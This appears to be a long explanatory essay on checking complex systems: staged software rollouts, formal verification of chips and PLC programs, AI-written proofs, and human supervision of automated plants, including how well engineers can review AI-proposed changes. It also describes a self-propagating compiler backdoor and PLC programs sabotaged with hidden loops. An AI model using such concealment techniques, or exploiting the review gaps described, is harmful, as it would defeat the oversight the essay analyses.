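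### Why errors spread, and how staged release limits them

A machinist's mistake usually spoils one part, but a mistake in a software update can affect millions of computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows devices (McManus, 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). The devices belonged to many organisations, but they ran the same software and received the same update remotely.

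Cloud services concentrate the risk further. Amazon and Microsoft together received about 62% of the world's spending on rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to Gartner figures in TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?*. Customers may also depend on a shared component without knowing it. During the DynamoDB failure, some users of the AWS database Redshift could not run queries in any region because Redshift was checking their identities in Northern Virginia.

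A staged release deliberately slows a change down. A company might send an update to 1% of its computers, wait a day, and expand to 10% and then to all of them only if nothing has gone wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to only 1% of the roughly 8.5 million devices it crashed, and had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

The first group also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If an update crashes a fraction *p* of computers at random, the chance of seeing at least one crash among *n* computers is

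1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An update that crashes one computer in a thousand has a 63% chance of crashing at least one in a group of 1,000, and will almost certainly crash at least one in a group of 10,000. When an update is released in stages to larger groups, a common fault therefore appears in the first stage, but a rare one may not appear until later.

Some faults also appear only under special conditions, such as a surge in traffic, so a company can release an update in careful stages and still find nothing wrong. Microsoft began rolling out its network fix in the summer, months before the defect caused an outage.

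Staged rollouts are hardest to justify for security patches. If a company patches 1% of its servers on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday, most stay exposed for two extra days, and attackers may exploit some flaws within days of their disclosure. Attackers can also use a patch to identify the flaw it repairs, and Google reported in November 2026 that they were using AI to do this. A company can shorten the waits to an hour each, but it will then miss any fault that takes longer to appear.

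## How designs too large to read are checked

Engineers can rarely test the design of even a small part of a chip on every possible input. An arithmetic unit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. If the unit also has memory, its output depends on earlier inputs too, so there are even more cases to test.

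Engineers can check a design too large to read in three ways. They can simulate a sample of cases and measure how much of the design the sample exercised. They can prove that a new version behaves exactly like an old one. They can also prove that a design has a stated property for all inputs.

### Simulation and coverage

Coverage measures how thorough a set of tests is. Code coverage is the share of a design's lines and branches that ran at least once during simulation. Functional coverage is the share of situations on an engineer's list that the tests produced. For the arithmetic unit, an engineer might sort each input into ten classes, such as zero, one and the largest possible value, and require at least one test for each of the 100 pairs of classes.

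For the counter that turns on a warning light at 200, a few tests that count past 200 and reset the counter may run every line of its code, giving 100% code coverage. Yet those tests may never reset the counter at the exact tick when it reaches 200. Functional coverage reveals that gap only if someone listed that situation. Coverage also records what ran but not whether the testbench compared the result with the right answer, so a testbench that checks nothing can still score 100%.

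Tools for measuring code coverage had existed since the early 1990s, but only 48% of the industry used them in 2007, according to a survey that Siemens cites.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers when it divided by certain large numbers. The Pentium worked out a quotient two bits at a time and used a table to choose each digit. Five table cells that a division could reach held 0 instead of 2. As a result, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

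Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong result. A simulation running 1,000 divisions a second would need 104 days, on average, to find one. Full code coverage would not have revealed the fault either, because the instruction that reads the table runs in every division, whatever the table contains.

Intel eventually offered to replace the processor for anyone who asked, and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Chipmakers then began to prove their arithmetic units correct. AMD had a proof made for the division algorithm of its K5 processor, and Intel later used proof instead of coverage-driven simulation as the main check on the execution units of its Core i7. Division suits this approach because its specification fits on one line:

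dividend = quotient × divisor + remainder, with 0 ≤ remainder < divisor.

Most other parts of a chip have no such short definition of correct behaviour. By 2022, engineers used formal property checking in 35% of chip designs, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*.

### Proving that two versions agree

Equivalence checking compares two versions of a circuit. The software feeds the same inputs to both and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their outputs differ. A program called a solver then either finds an input that makes this gate output 1 or proves that there is none. If there is none, the two versions produce the same outputs for every input.

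Suppose synthesis replaces (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*) with *a* AND (*b* OR *c*), which saves a gate. Three inputs give only eight cases, which a person could check by hand. The solver can also handle hundreds of inputs, because it works on the formula itself instead of listing the cases. For a whole chip, the software usually matches the flip-flops in the two versions and compares the logic between flip-flops piece by piece. Multipliers are still difficult, because two of them can compute the same product in very different ways.

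The new version inherits any faults of the old one. If the Pentium's RTL contained the faulty table, a check of its gates against that RTL would have passed.

The same technique can check translations. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a tool that verifies ladder diagrams, which are PLC programs drawn like relay circuits. The tool must translate each diagram for a solver, and if it translates a symbol incorrectly, it verifies a program that the engineer did not write. To check the translation, the researchers compared one cycle of each translated program with one cycle of the C code that a separate compiler produced from the same file. They collected 413 programs from public repositories. The tool rejected most of them because they used features it does not support, but the two versions matched for all 104 programs that the researchers could compare. They also planted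 errors to confirm that the comparison would detect a difference.

### A motor interlock in a model checker

A model checker looks for any sequence of inputs that makes a program violate a stated property. Suppose a PLC runs a motor through two heavy switches, one for forward and one for reverse. If both are on at once, they short-circuit the power supply. An operator has three buttons, F, R and stop, and the PLC carries out two rules in order in every cycle:

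forward = (F OR forward) AND NOT stop AND NOT reverse

reverse = (R OR reverse) AND NOT stop AND NOT F

The property to prove is that forward and reverse are never on together. The model checker starts with both off, tries all eight combinations of buttons, and repeats this from every new state it reaches. It finds a violation in the second cycle.

| Cycle | F | R | Stop | Forward switch | Reverse switch |
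|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed | Released | Released | On | Off |
| 2 | Released | Pressed | Released | On | On |

The second rule checks whether someone is pressing the F button, when it should check whether the forward switch is on. A tester who pressed both buttons at once would have missed the fault, because reverse stays off in that case.

The engineer changes "NOT F" to "NOT forward" and runs the model checker again. The program can now reach only three states: both switches off, forward on, or reverse on. The buttons can be in eight combinations in each state, so the checker has 24 steps to check, and none of them turns both switches on. The property therefore holds however long the motor runs, although ten cycles alone allow more than a billion sequences of button presses.

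Larger programs have too many states to list, since a single 16-bit timer has 65,536 values. Many tools therefore ask a solver whether the property can fail within the first *k* cycles. This is good for finding faults, but if a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, 100 cycles cover only one second of operation. A method called *k*-induction can extend the result to all future cycles by proving two statements:

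1. The property holds in the first *k* cycles.
2. Whenever it holds for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

For the corrected interlock, *k* = 1 is enough, because the second rule never turns reverse on while forward is on.

The European physics laboratory CERN has used a tool of this kind, PLCverif, since 2019. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report in *ESBMC-PLC+* that it found faults in an accelerator's safety interlocks that manual review had missed. Their own tool gave no wrong answers on 241 ladder programs from a test suite and proved 127 of them safe. It could find violations of properties that depend on a long history but could not prove that such properties hold.

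### How many chips work the first time

Chipmakers use all these methods, yet most new chips still need corrections after the first ones are made. The best-known figures come from a survey that Siemens, which sells verification tools, has run with Wilson Research Group since 2007. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, 320 working on ordinary chips and 284 on FPGAs. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were late, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*.

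The survey also covers first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip was good enough for production. The figures below exclude FPGAs and come from Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| Average over about 20 years before 2022 | About 30% |
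| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The long-term trend is less certain than it looks in the table. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that in 2024 the organisers switched from recruiting participants from industry lists to using a sample provider, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

The drop from 14% to 5% happened under the new method and is too large to be due to chance. If all 320 participants answered the question, the margin of error on the 5% is only about 2.4 percentage points. But more of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially hard to get right. Harry Foster, a chief scientist for verification at Siemens, warns that the survey does not establish a cause.

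The 95% figure means that engineers found faults in the first chips and had to pay for at least one more round of manufacturing, not that 95% of chips reach customers with serious faults. Logic errors are still a major cause, but participants also reported problems with firmware, power, timing and security. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a chip can fail even after its tests reach full coverage and its formal properties pass, because hardware and software may interact in ways that nobody checked.

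### Proving the wrong property

How useful a proof is depends on the property it establishes. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a set of test programs for PLC verification tools. Its sources include two public collections of controllers for water tanks and water treatment, each containing normal programs and sabotaged copies. The obvious safety property to check was that the valves obey their interlock, but every sabotaged program satisfied it.

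The saboteurs had left the valve logic alone and added a loop that never ends. In one version, the program waits for a number to reach a limit by repeatedly squaring it, but the number starts at zero. When a particular sensor reading triggers the loop, the controller hangs in the middle of a cycle. Only the normal programs finish every cycle, a difference the researchers discovered by reading the added code and in no other way.

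A property can also be too strict. CONTROLLINO, a maker of PLC boards, supplies an example program for a stairwell light, with a timer that deliberately keeps the light on for 20 seconds after someone passes. An engineer who overlooks the timer might write a property that allows the light to be on only while the motion sensor or the manual switch is on. The model checker refutes that property after two cycles, but the mistake is in the property. The tool also warned about a real fault that this property does not cover. Pressing a button turns the manual setting on, and the next instruction in the same cycle turns it off again, so the buttons can never switch on the light.

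A proof can show only that a design meets its stated requirements, so it cannot reveal that a requirement is missing. The AI-designed processors that lacked performance counters and some instructions passed their tests because nobody had asked for those features.

### When the machine differs from the model

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and the model may leave out something that matters. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, give the example of an alarm that should go off when a tank is at least 80% full. The level sensor gives a reading from 0 to 1,023, and the program converts it to a percentage:

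percent = reading × 100 / 1,023.

The model checker proved that the alarm always works, assuming that the controller stores whole numbers in 32 bits. But some cheap Arduino boards use 16 bits and cannot store a number above 32,767. The program calculates how full the tank is by multiplying the reading by 100 and dividing by 1,023. At a reading of 898, the tank is 88% full and the product should be 89,800. On a 16-bit board it wraps around to 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264, so the program calculates 23% and the alarm does not sound. Even the largest 16-bit number divided by 1,023 gives only 32, so the alarm can never go off on such a board.

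To avoid false alarms, the model checker needs the sensor's real range as well as the 16-bit limit. When the researchers gave it only the 16-bit limit for 123 real programs, it reported faults in 54 of them. All were false alarms that depended on sensor readings the hardware cannot produce, such as −32,764. Adding the sensor's real range removed all 54 false alarms, but the tool still could not prove those programs safe. In total, it proved 32 programs safe and left 91 undecided.

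None of the 123 programs had a genuine fault of this kind, so the problem seems to be rare, at least in public programs that mostly use on-off logic and timers. The researchers have not yet run the alarm program on a real board. Other differences between model and machine may be more common. The proof for the motor interlock, for example, assumes that a switch opens when the program turns it off. If the forward switch's contacts have welded together, the program can cause a short circuit by turning on reverse.

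### Trusting the tools

The software that checks a design can itself be faulty or deliberately corrupted. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in a 1984 lecture. A compiler translates the text of a program into instructions for the processor. Someone could add malicious code to a compiler so that it secretly inserts a back door whenever it translates the login program, and copies the malicious code whenever it translates a new version of the compiler. The attacker could then delete that code from the compiler's source text. Every later version would still contain it, though anyone who read the source text of both programs would find nothing wrong.

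One defence is to compile the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results. Another is to check the compiler's output instead of trusting it, as the seL4 project now does for its small operating-system kernel, which controls access to a computer's processor and memory. The original proof by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, a separate tool now proves that the compiled instructions match the verified program, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The project still has to trust its model of the hardware, which does not cover secrets that leak through timing.

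Proofs can also make the tools more reliable. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, on randomly generated programs. The seL4 project quotes their finding that, as of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they found no errors that produced wrong code.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq reduce the amount of software that people have to trust. They verify every step of a proof with a small program called a kernel, so the proof's author does not have to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if an AI model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

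Even a small kernel can have faults. In summer 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let a false proof through, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. There can also be faults in the unproved software that a proved program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which had not been proved correct.

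### Proofs written by AI

For a long time, the main obstacle to proving software correct was the amount of work it took. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, and Anthropic estimates that verification took 20.

AI models can now write such proofs far faster. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, Claude turned existing test programs into precise specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. When Claude found a fault, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version. One fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes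 of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the proofs | People | Claude |
| What they cover | One kernel | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| What they establish | The kernel does what its specification describes | Test programs built from the libraries do not crash on inputs up to a set size |
| Main assumptions | Hardware, and originally the compiler, is correct | One thread at a time, on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified model of Linux |

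seL4's proofs establish much more about each line of code than a proof that a program never crashes. A decompression library could be proved never to crash and still always return the wrong text. But seL4's proofs took 20 person-years, far more work than most software projects can take on, so even a limited proof is often an improvement on testing alone.

Claude's ability to produce machine-checked proofs has improved quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports an earlier experiment in which Claude could complete many steps of a proof but still needed an expert to act as project manager. In September 2026, a team of Claude agents finished a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Lean checked the proof and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard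 mathematics library. The second check guards against a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Chip verification is changing more slowly. In the 2026 Siemens survey, 82.8% of participants used AI in verification beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. The most common uses were finding the causes of faults, writing tests and analysing coverage.

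### Is checking easier than designing?

People often argue that it is safe to let AI design things humans could not, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Mathematics offers the best support for this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line a second would take 197 days without a break, but a computer can check every step. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted the result of the computer's check before he could follow the argument. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet," he said, according to WGCU's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

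This works because the theorem is short and mathematicians agree on its meaning. An Anthropic experiment shows how much harder checking becomes when nobody states what the program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the company's researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic errors.

| Method | Errors found from the code alone | Errors found when told which rule to check |
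|---|---|---|
| AI review of the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Telling the models the rule gave them a large hint, because the researchers chose rules they knew the programs broke. A reviewer of a new design has no such hint. The results without the hint may also overstate the models' ability, since some models could recall many of the older errors from their training. But a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 errors by reviewing the code alone, so models are getting better at working out what a program should do.

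Checking is also slow when it depends on people. By May 2026 another Anthropic model had reported 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source software, but outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). About 91% of those reviewed were real, though the firms probably received the most promising ones. The model was much worse at judging severity. Only one of eight published flaws that it had rated critical kept that rating, because the danger depended on how people used the software and who had access to it.

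It is also not always easier for a computer to check a design than for a person or an AI model to produce it. A checker can quickly confirm a finished proof, but a person or a program has to find the proof first. An engineer can write the alarm program in minutes, while a solver may fail to determine whether a program of similar size is safe, as it did for 91 of the 123 PLC programs. In chip design, verification takes about half of project time.

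Checking a design is easier than producing it when there is a complete, precise specification and a proof or an efficient test that the design meets it. A controller for a whole plant may have neither. Its owner can prove that two valves never open together, but a model checker cannot use "run the plant well" as a property to check.

### Why tests should come from someone else

If the author of a design also writes its tests, one misunderstanding can appear in both. Suppose an engineer misreads one requirement in 20, and a separate tester does too. If their mistakes are independent, both misread only one requirement in 400, but the rate stays close to one in 20 when one person or language model does both jobs. The gripper program that passed its formal checks in PLCWorld failed this way.

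Programs written separately can still share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two language models with similar training data may also miss the same errors, so using a second model to write the tests helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

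A test is better if it relies on a different source of knowledge from the design. Verkor's agent tested its design against the reference simulator Spike, which other people had written. According to Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, the company's design agents check each decision with conventional simulation and analysis software, though it gives no independent measurements of how many errors this catches. For a physical machine, a measurement is often the most independent test available, because a sensor works the same way however the designer interpreted the requirements.

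Someone still has to compare the parts of a verified system with one another. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, proves which AI model produced a particular answer. Its two separate programs for checking these proofs agreed on every test. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers do not promise that their paper, formal description and running code all describe the same system. A person has to read the formal statements and compare them by hand.

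## What happens to people who supervise automated plants

Operators at the Yokkaichi plant used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, and now they watch a computer do it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that supervising is in some ways harder than operating, because automation gives people a task that only someone in continuous control of the plant could do well.

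### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a plant because they consider operators slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators do the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from the computer. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. If the level in a tank then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. The computer also tends to hand over control when something unusual has happened and the operator needs extra skill.

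Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they soon forget what they only hear in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators' skills that later generations would not have. A recruit who joined Yokkaichi after the learned controller took over in 2022 may never have controlled that column's level by hand for a whole shift.

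Laboratory studies from around 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

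Even an alert operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer can weigh more variables than a person and do it faster. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Bainbridge's five-page paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and it includes an anecdote about a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge connects this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. Skilled operators know they can take over if necessary, and without that confidence the job is both boring and a great responsibility.

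### Lost skill, lost awareness and automation bias

Suppose an operator has to take over control of the tank that feeds a distillation column. An operator who has lost the necessary skill sees that the level is low but opens the valve too far. One who has lost awareness can handle the valve well but does not know that the column is about to draw much more liquid. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. An operator with this bias sees a second gauge reading 176 centimetres and still believes the computer's figure of 200.

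Skill fades over months or years, while an operator can lack awareness of the process on the first day of a job and regain it fairly quickly. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Automation bias can affect someone who is skilled and fully informed, so more practice at manual control may not reduce it.

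Automatic control can also make it harder for operators to stay aware of the plant's condition, because it compensates for a developing fault and may hide the trend until it can no longer compensate.

### Four groups in a simulated control room

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an experiment with a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided 92 participants into four groups of 23 and gave each group more support than the one before.

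| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Every participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off many alarms, and only a worker outside the control room could repair it. Participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

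In the AI adviser described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), a probability model compares the readings with those expected from a healthy plant, identifies the fault, and predicts the next ten minutes. It then recommends a range for each setting, and a program trained by reinforcement learning picks a value. The system discards any value outside the range. For the first fault, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the program chose 5.6.

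Nearly everyone dealt with the first fault. For the other two, Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression, to estimate each group's chance of success from data on 87 of the participants.

| Fault | Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supply | Network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply | Regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
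| Reactor cooling, with alarm flood | Network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Reactor cooling, with alarm flood | Regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In both models, the alarm flood was by far the hardest test, and the group without prioritised alarms did worst in it. Group 2, which had paper procedures and no AI, did best according to the network, but group 4 did best according to the regression. The regression treats the group number as a quantity with a single coefficient, so it can hardly show a peak at group 2. The steady rise it shows from group 1 to group 4 is therefore partly a product of the method.

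Direct comparisons between neighbouring groups are more reliable. During the alarm flood, people with prioritised alarms failed less often than people without them, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Neither on-screen procedures nor AI advice made a statistically significant difference to the failure rate. The benefit of prioritised alarms still needs confirmation, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

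People who had AI advice reacted sooner to the two easier faults and restored the pressure faster. This contradicts Bainbridge's prediction that people following a computer's advice would react more slowly than people who worked out the steps themselves. The prediction may still hold for experts, since none took part in this experiment.

The participants' behaviour suggests why advice helped less in the flood. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them concentrated on it alone. Several people did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Many preferred the ordinary procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using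 the AI.

### Faster, but less aware

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also measured workload and awareness in 48 people, 25 of whom had AI advice. The advice did not significantly change overall workload on a standard questionnaire, although they write in the abstract that it can reduce it. Only the questionnaire's frustration score changed, and it was lower with the advice. Heart rates were also slightly lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

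The two groups' ratings of their own awareness after each fault did not differ significantly. But when the researchers interrupted the task to ask what was happening and what would happen next, the people with AI advice scored lower. These questions may be the better measure, because people who have lost track of a situation may not know it. If so, an operator with an AI adviser could fix a fault faster and still be less prepared for the next one.

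Most participants in these experiments were chemical engineering students, and the average age in the four-group experiment was 25. Each session lasted two hours, half of it training, and mistakes could not hurt anyone. The two papers used the same simulator and probably many of the same people, so their results do not independently confirm each other. The experiments also can't show whether automation erodes skill, because beginners have little skill to lose and two hours is too short to lose it.

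### When wrong advice comes first

The AI adviser in the formaldehyde plant usually gave good advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested what happens in a judicial setting when the advice is wrong. Members of the public read witness statements about a crime and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave its own rating, which was correct in two cases and contradicted the statements in a third case.

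One group saw the AI's rating before making their own judgement, and the other judged first. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's rating first. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright. Many others moved away from it but not far enough, for example by choosing "medium" when the statements clearly pointed to innocence.

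Judging first improved people's first judgements, but the benefit did not last. When they then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result.

Wrong advice harmed performance more than correct advice improved it. People who saw correct advice early were more accurate in the first experiment, but not in the larger one.

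Industrial systems often use the riskier order, in which people see the AI's advice before they form their own judgement. An engineer at Evonik sees the recommended setting before deciding what to do, and a machinist sees the proposed tool route before approving it. Agudo and colleagues did not test anyone in a plant, and professionals may resist wrong advice better than members of the public, particularly if they can measure the result. But the study's results suggest that a company which asks engineers to judge first should also record that judgement. If it differs from the AI's, a third person can decide between them. Agudo and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives the second opinion and another person or a committee examines disagreements.

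### The alarm flood at Toledo

On 20 September 2022 a fire killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. It began with a leak in one unit, which led operators to shut down others. Later decisions sent liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. The drum filled and overflowed into pipes leading to furnaces and boilers.

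Several workers were told to drain the drum as fast as they could. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the brothers may have thought it held a solution of amine in water. They opened the drum and released the liquid onto the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud. The cloud ignited at about 6:46 p.m., according to the board's *BP Husky Investigation Update*.

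In the nearly 12 hours before the fire, the control room received 3,712 alarms, or about 309 an hour. Under industry guidance, each operator should receive an average of about 6 an hour and can manage at most 12 an hour over long periods, and more than 10 in ten minutes is a flood. Even if four operators had shared the alarms equally, each would have faced about 77 an hour, or 13 every ten minutes. The Board found that the flood overwhelmed and distracted the operators and contributed to delays and errors in their response.

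The alarms were only one cause of the accident. The refinery's safeguards, including safety instrumented systems, did not stop the liquid from overflowing into the fuel gas system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), discusses reliance on human intervention as part of that failure. Nobody shut the process down in time. Naphtha had also begun to fill the same drum in 2019, and the company's investigators noticed the warning signs but assigned no action to prevent a recurrence. With fewer alarms the operators might have reacted sooner, but better overflow protection might have prevented the accident even if they had not.

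Monthly averages can hide such a flood. A control desk with 6 alarms an hour for 30 days, except for 12 hours with 309 an hour, would average only 11 an hour for the month. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes guidance on alarms, to include performance targets for short floods. The refinery's new owner has since revised its alarm policy and now reviews every ten-minute period in which a desk exceeds a set number of alarms, as the Board recorded when it closed its recommendation. These reviews will help the company find the alarms that cause floods, but how much they help the operators will not be clear until another serious disturbance.

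### One reviewer and 1,000 changes

People who approve an AI system's work in advance can also have more to review than they have time for. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes a week to a plant's control programs, and 20 of them (2%) are faulty. An engineer with 40 hours to review all the changes could spend an average of 2.4 minutes on each. The engineer could instead spend 12 minutes on each of 200 changes and release the other 800 without review.

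The number of faults the engineer catches is

faults caught = *N* × *p* × *f* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of changes, *p* is the share that are faulty, *f* is the share of the faulty changes that the engineer examines, and *d* is the chance of spotting a fault in an examined change. Assume that *d* is 10% for a quick look and 90% for a careful review.

| Method | Faulty changes examined | Caught | Released |
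|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval of all 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Careful review of a random 200 | 4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Careful review of the 200 riskiest, if these include 60% of the faults | 12 | 10.8 | 9.2 |

Careful review of a random fifth of changes catches more faults than quick approval of everything, but this depends on the invented detection rates. If a quick look found more than 18% of faults, quick approval would catch more. Choosing the right changes to review matters much more. An engineer could start with changes to interlocks and leave changes to screen colours until last.

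Neither method of careful review has a person check every change. If every change had to wait for careful approval, the queue would grow by 800 a week. With quick approval, a person signs off on every change, but 18 of the 20 faulty ones still get through. A company can test how well its review works by adding known faults to some test changes and counting how many the engineer catches.

Better AI could make the engineer's job harder. If the proportion of faulty changes falls from one in 50 to one in 500, the engineer may pay less attention. The plant would still be safer overall, because 2 faults a week are fewer than 18 even if the engineer misses both.

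### When a person adds nothing

A reviewer can also reject good changes. If the engineer in the quick-approval example wrongly blocks 1% of the 980 good changes, they block about 10 good changes for every 2 faulty ones they catch. The approval step is then worth having only if the benefit of stopping a faulty change is about five times the harm of blocking a good one, before counting the engineer's salary. That may well be true for a change to a high-pressure reactor, but it may not be for a small change to a cooling fan.

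Bainbridge warned about automation but also saw cases where people should not be part of the response to a failure. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, no operator can work out what is happening in time, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

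A person's intervention can also turn a minor fault into a disaster. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators cut back the flow because they believed from their instrument readings that the system had too much water. Part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

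It is hard to estimate how many accidents automation prevents, because a successful automatic shutdown usually causes only a few hours of lost production and no investigation is published. Accident reports therefore tend to make automation look worse than it is. Some small experiments show benefits. Bainbridge cites one in which pilots controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. In another experiment, however, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer's decisions.

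Human review is most useful when the person has information that the computer lacks, such as the reading on a separate gauge, and enough time to use it. An operator who has five seconds to approve a decision, and only the computer's own display to judge it by, will probably delay the decision without improving it much.

### Drills, manual periods and displays

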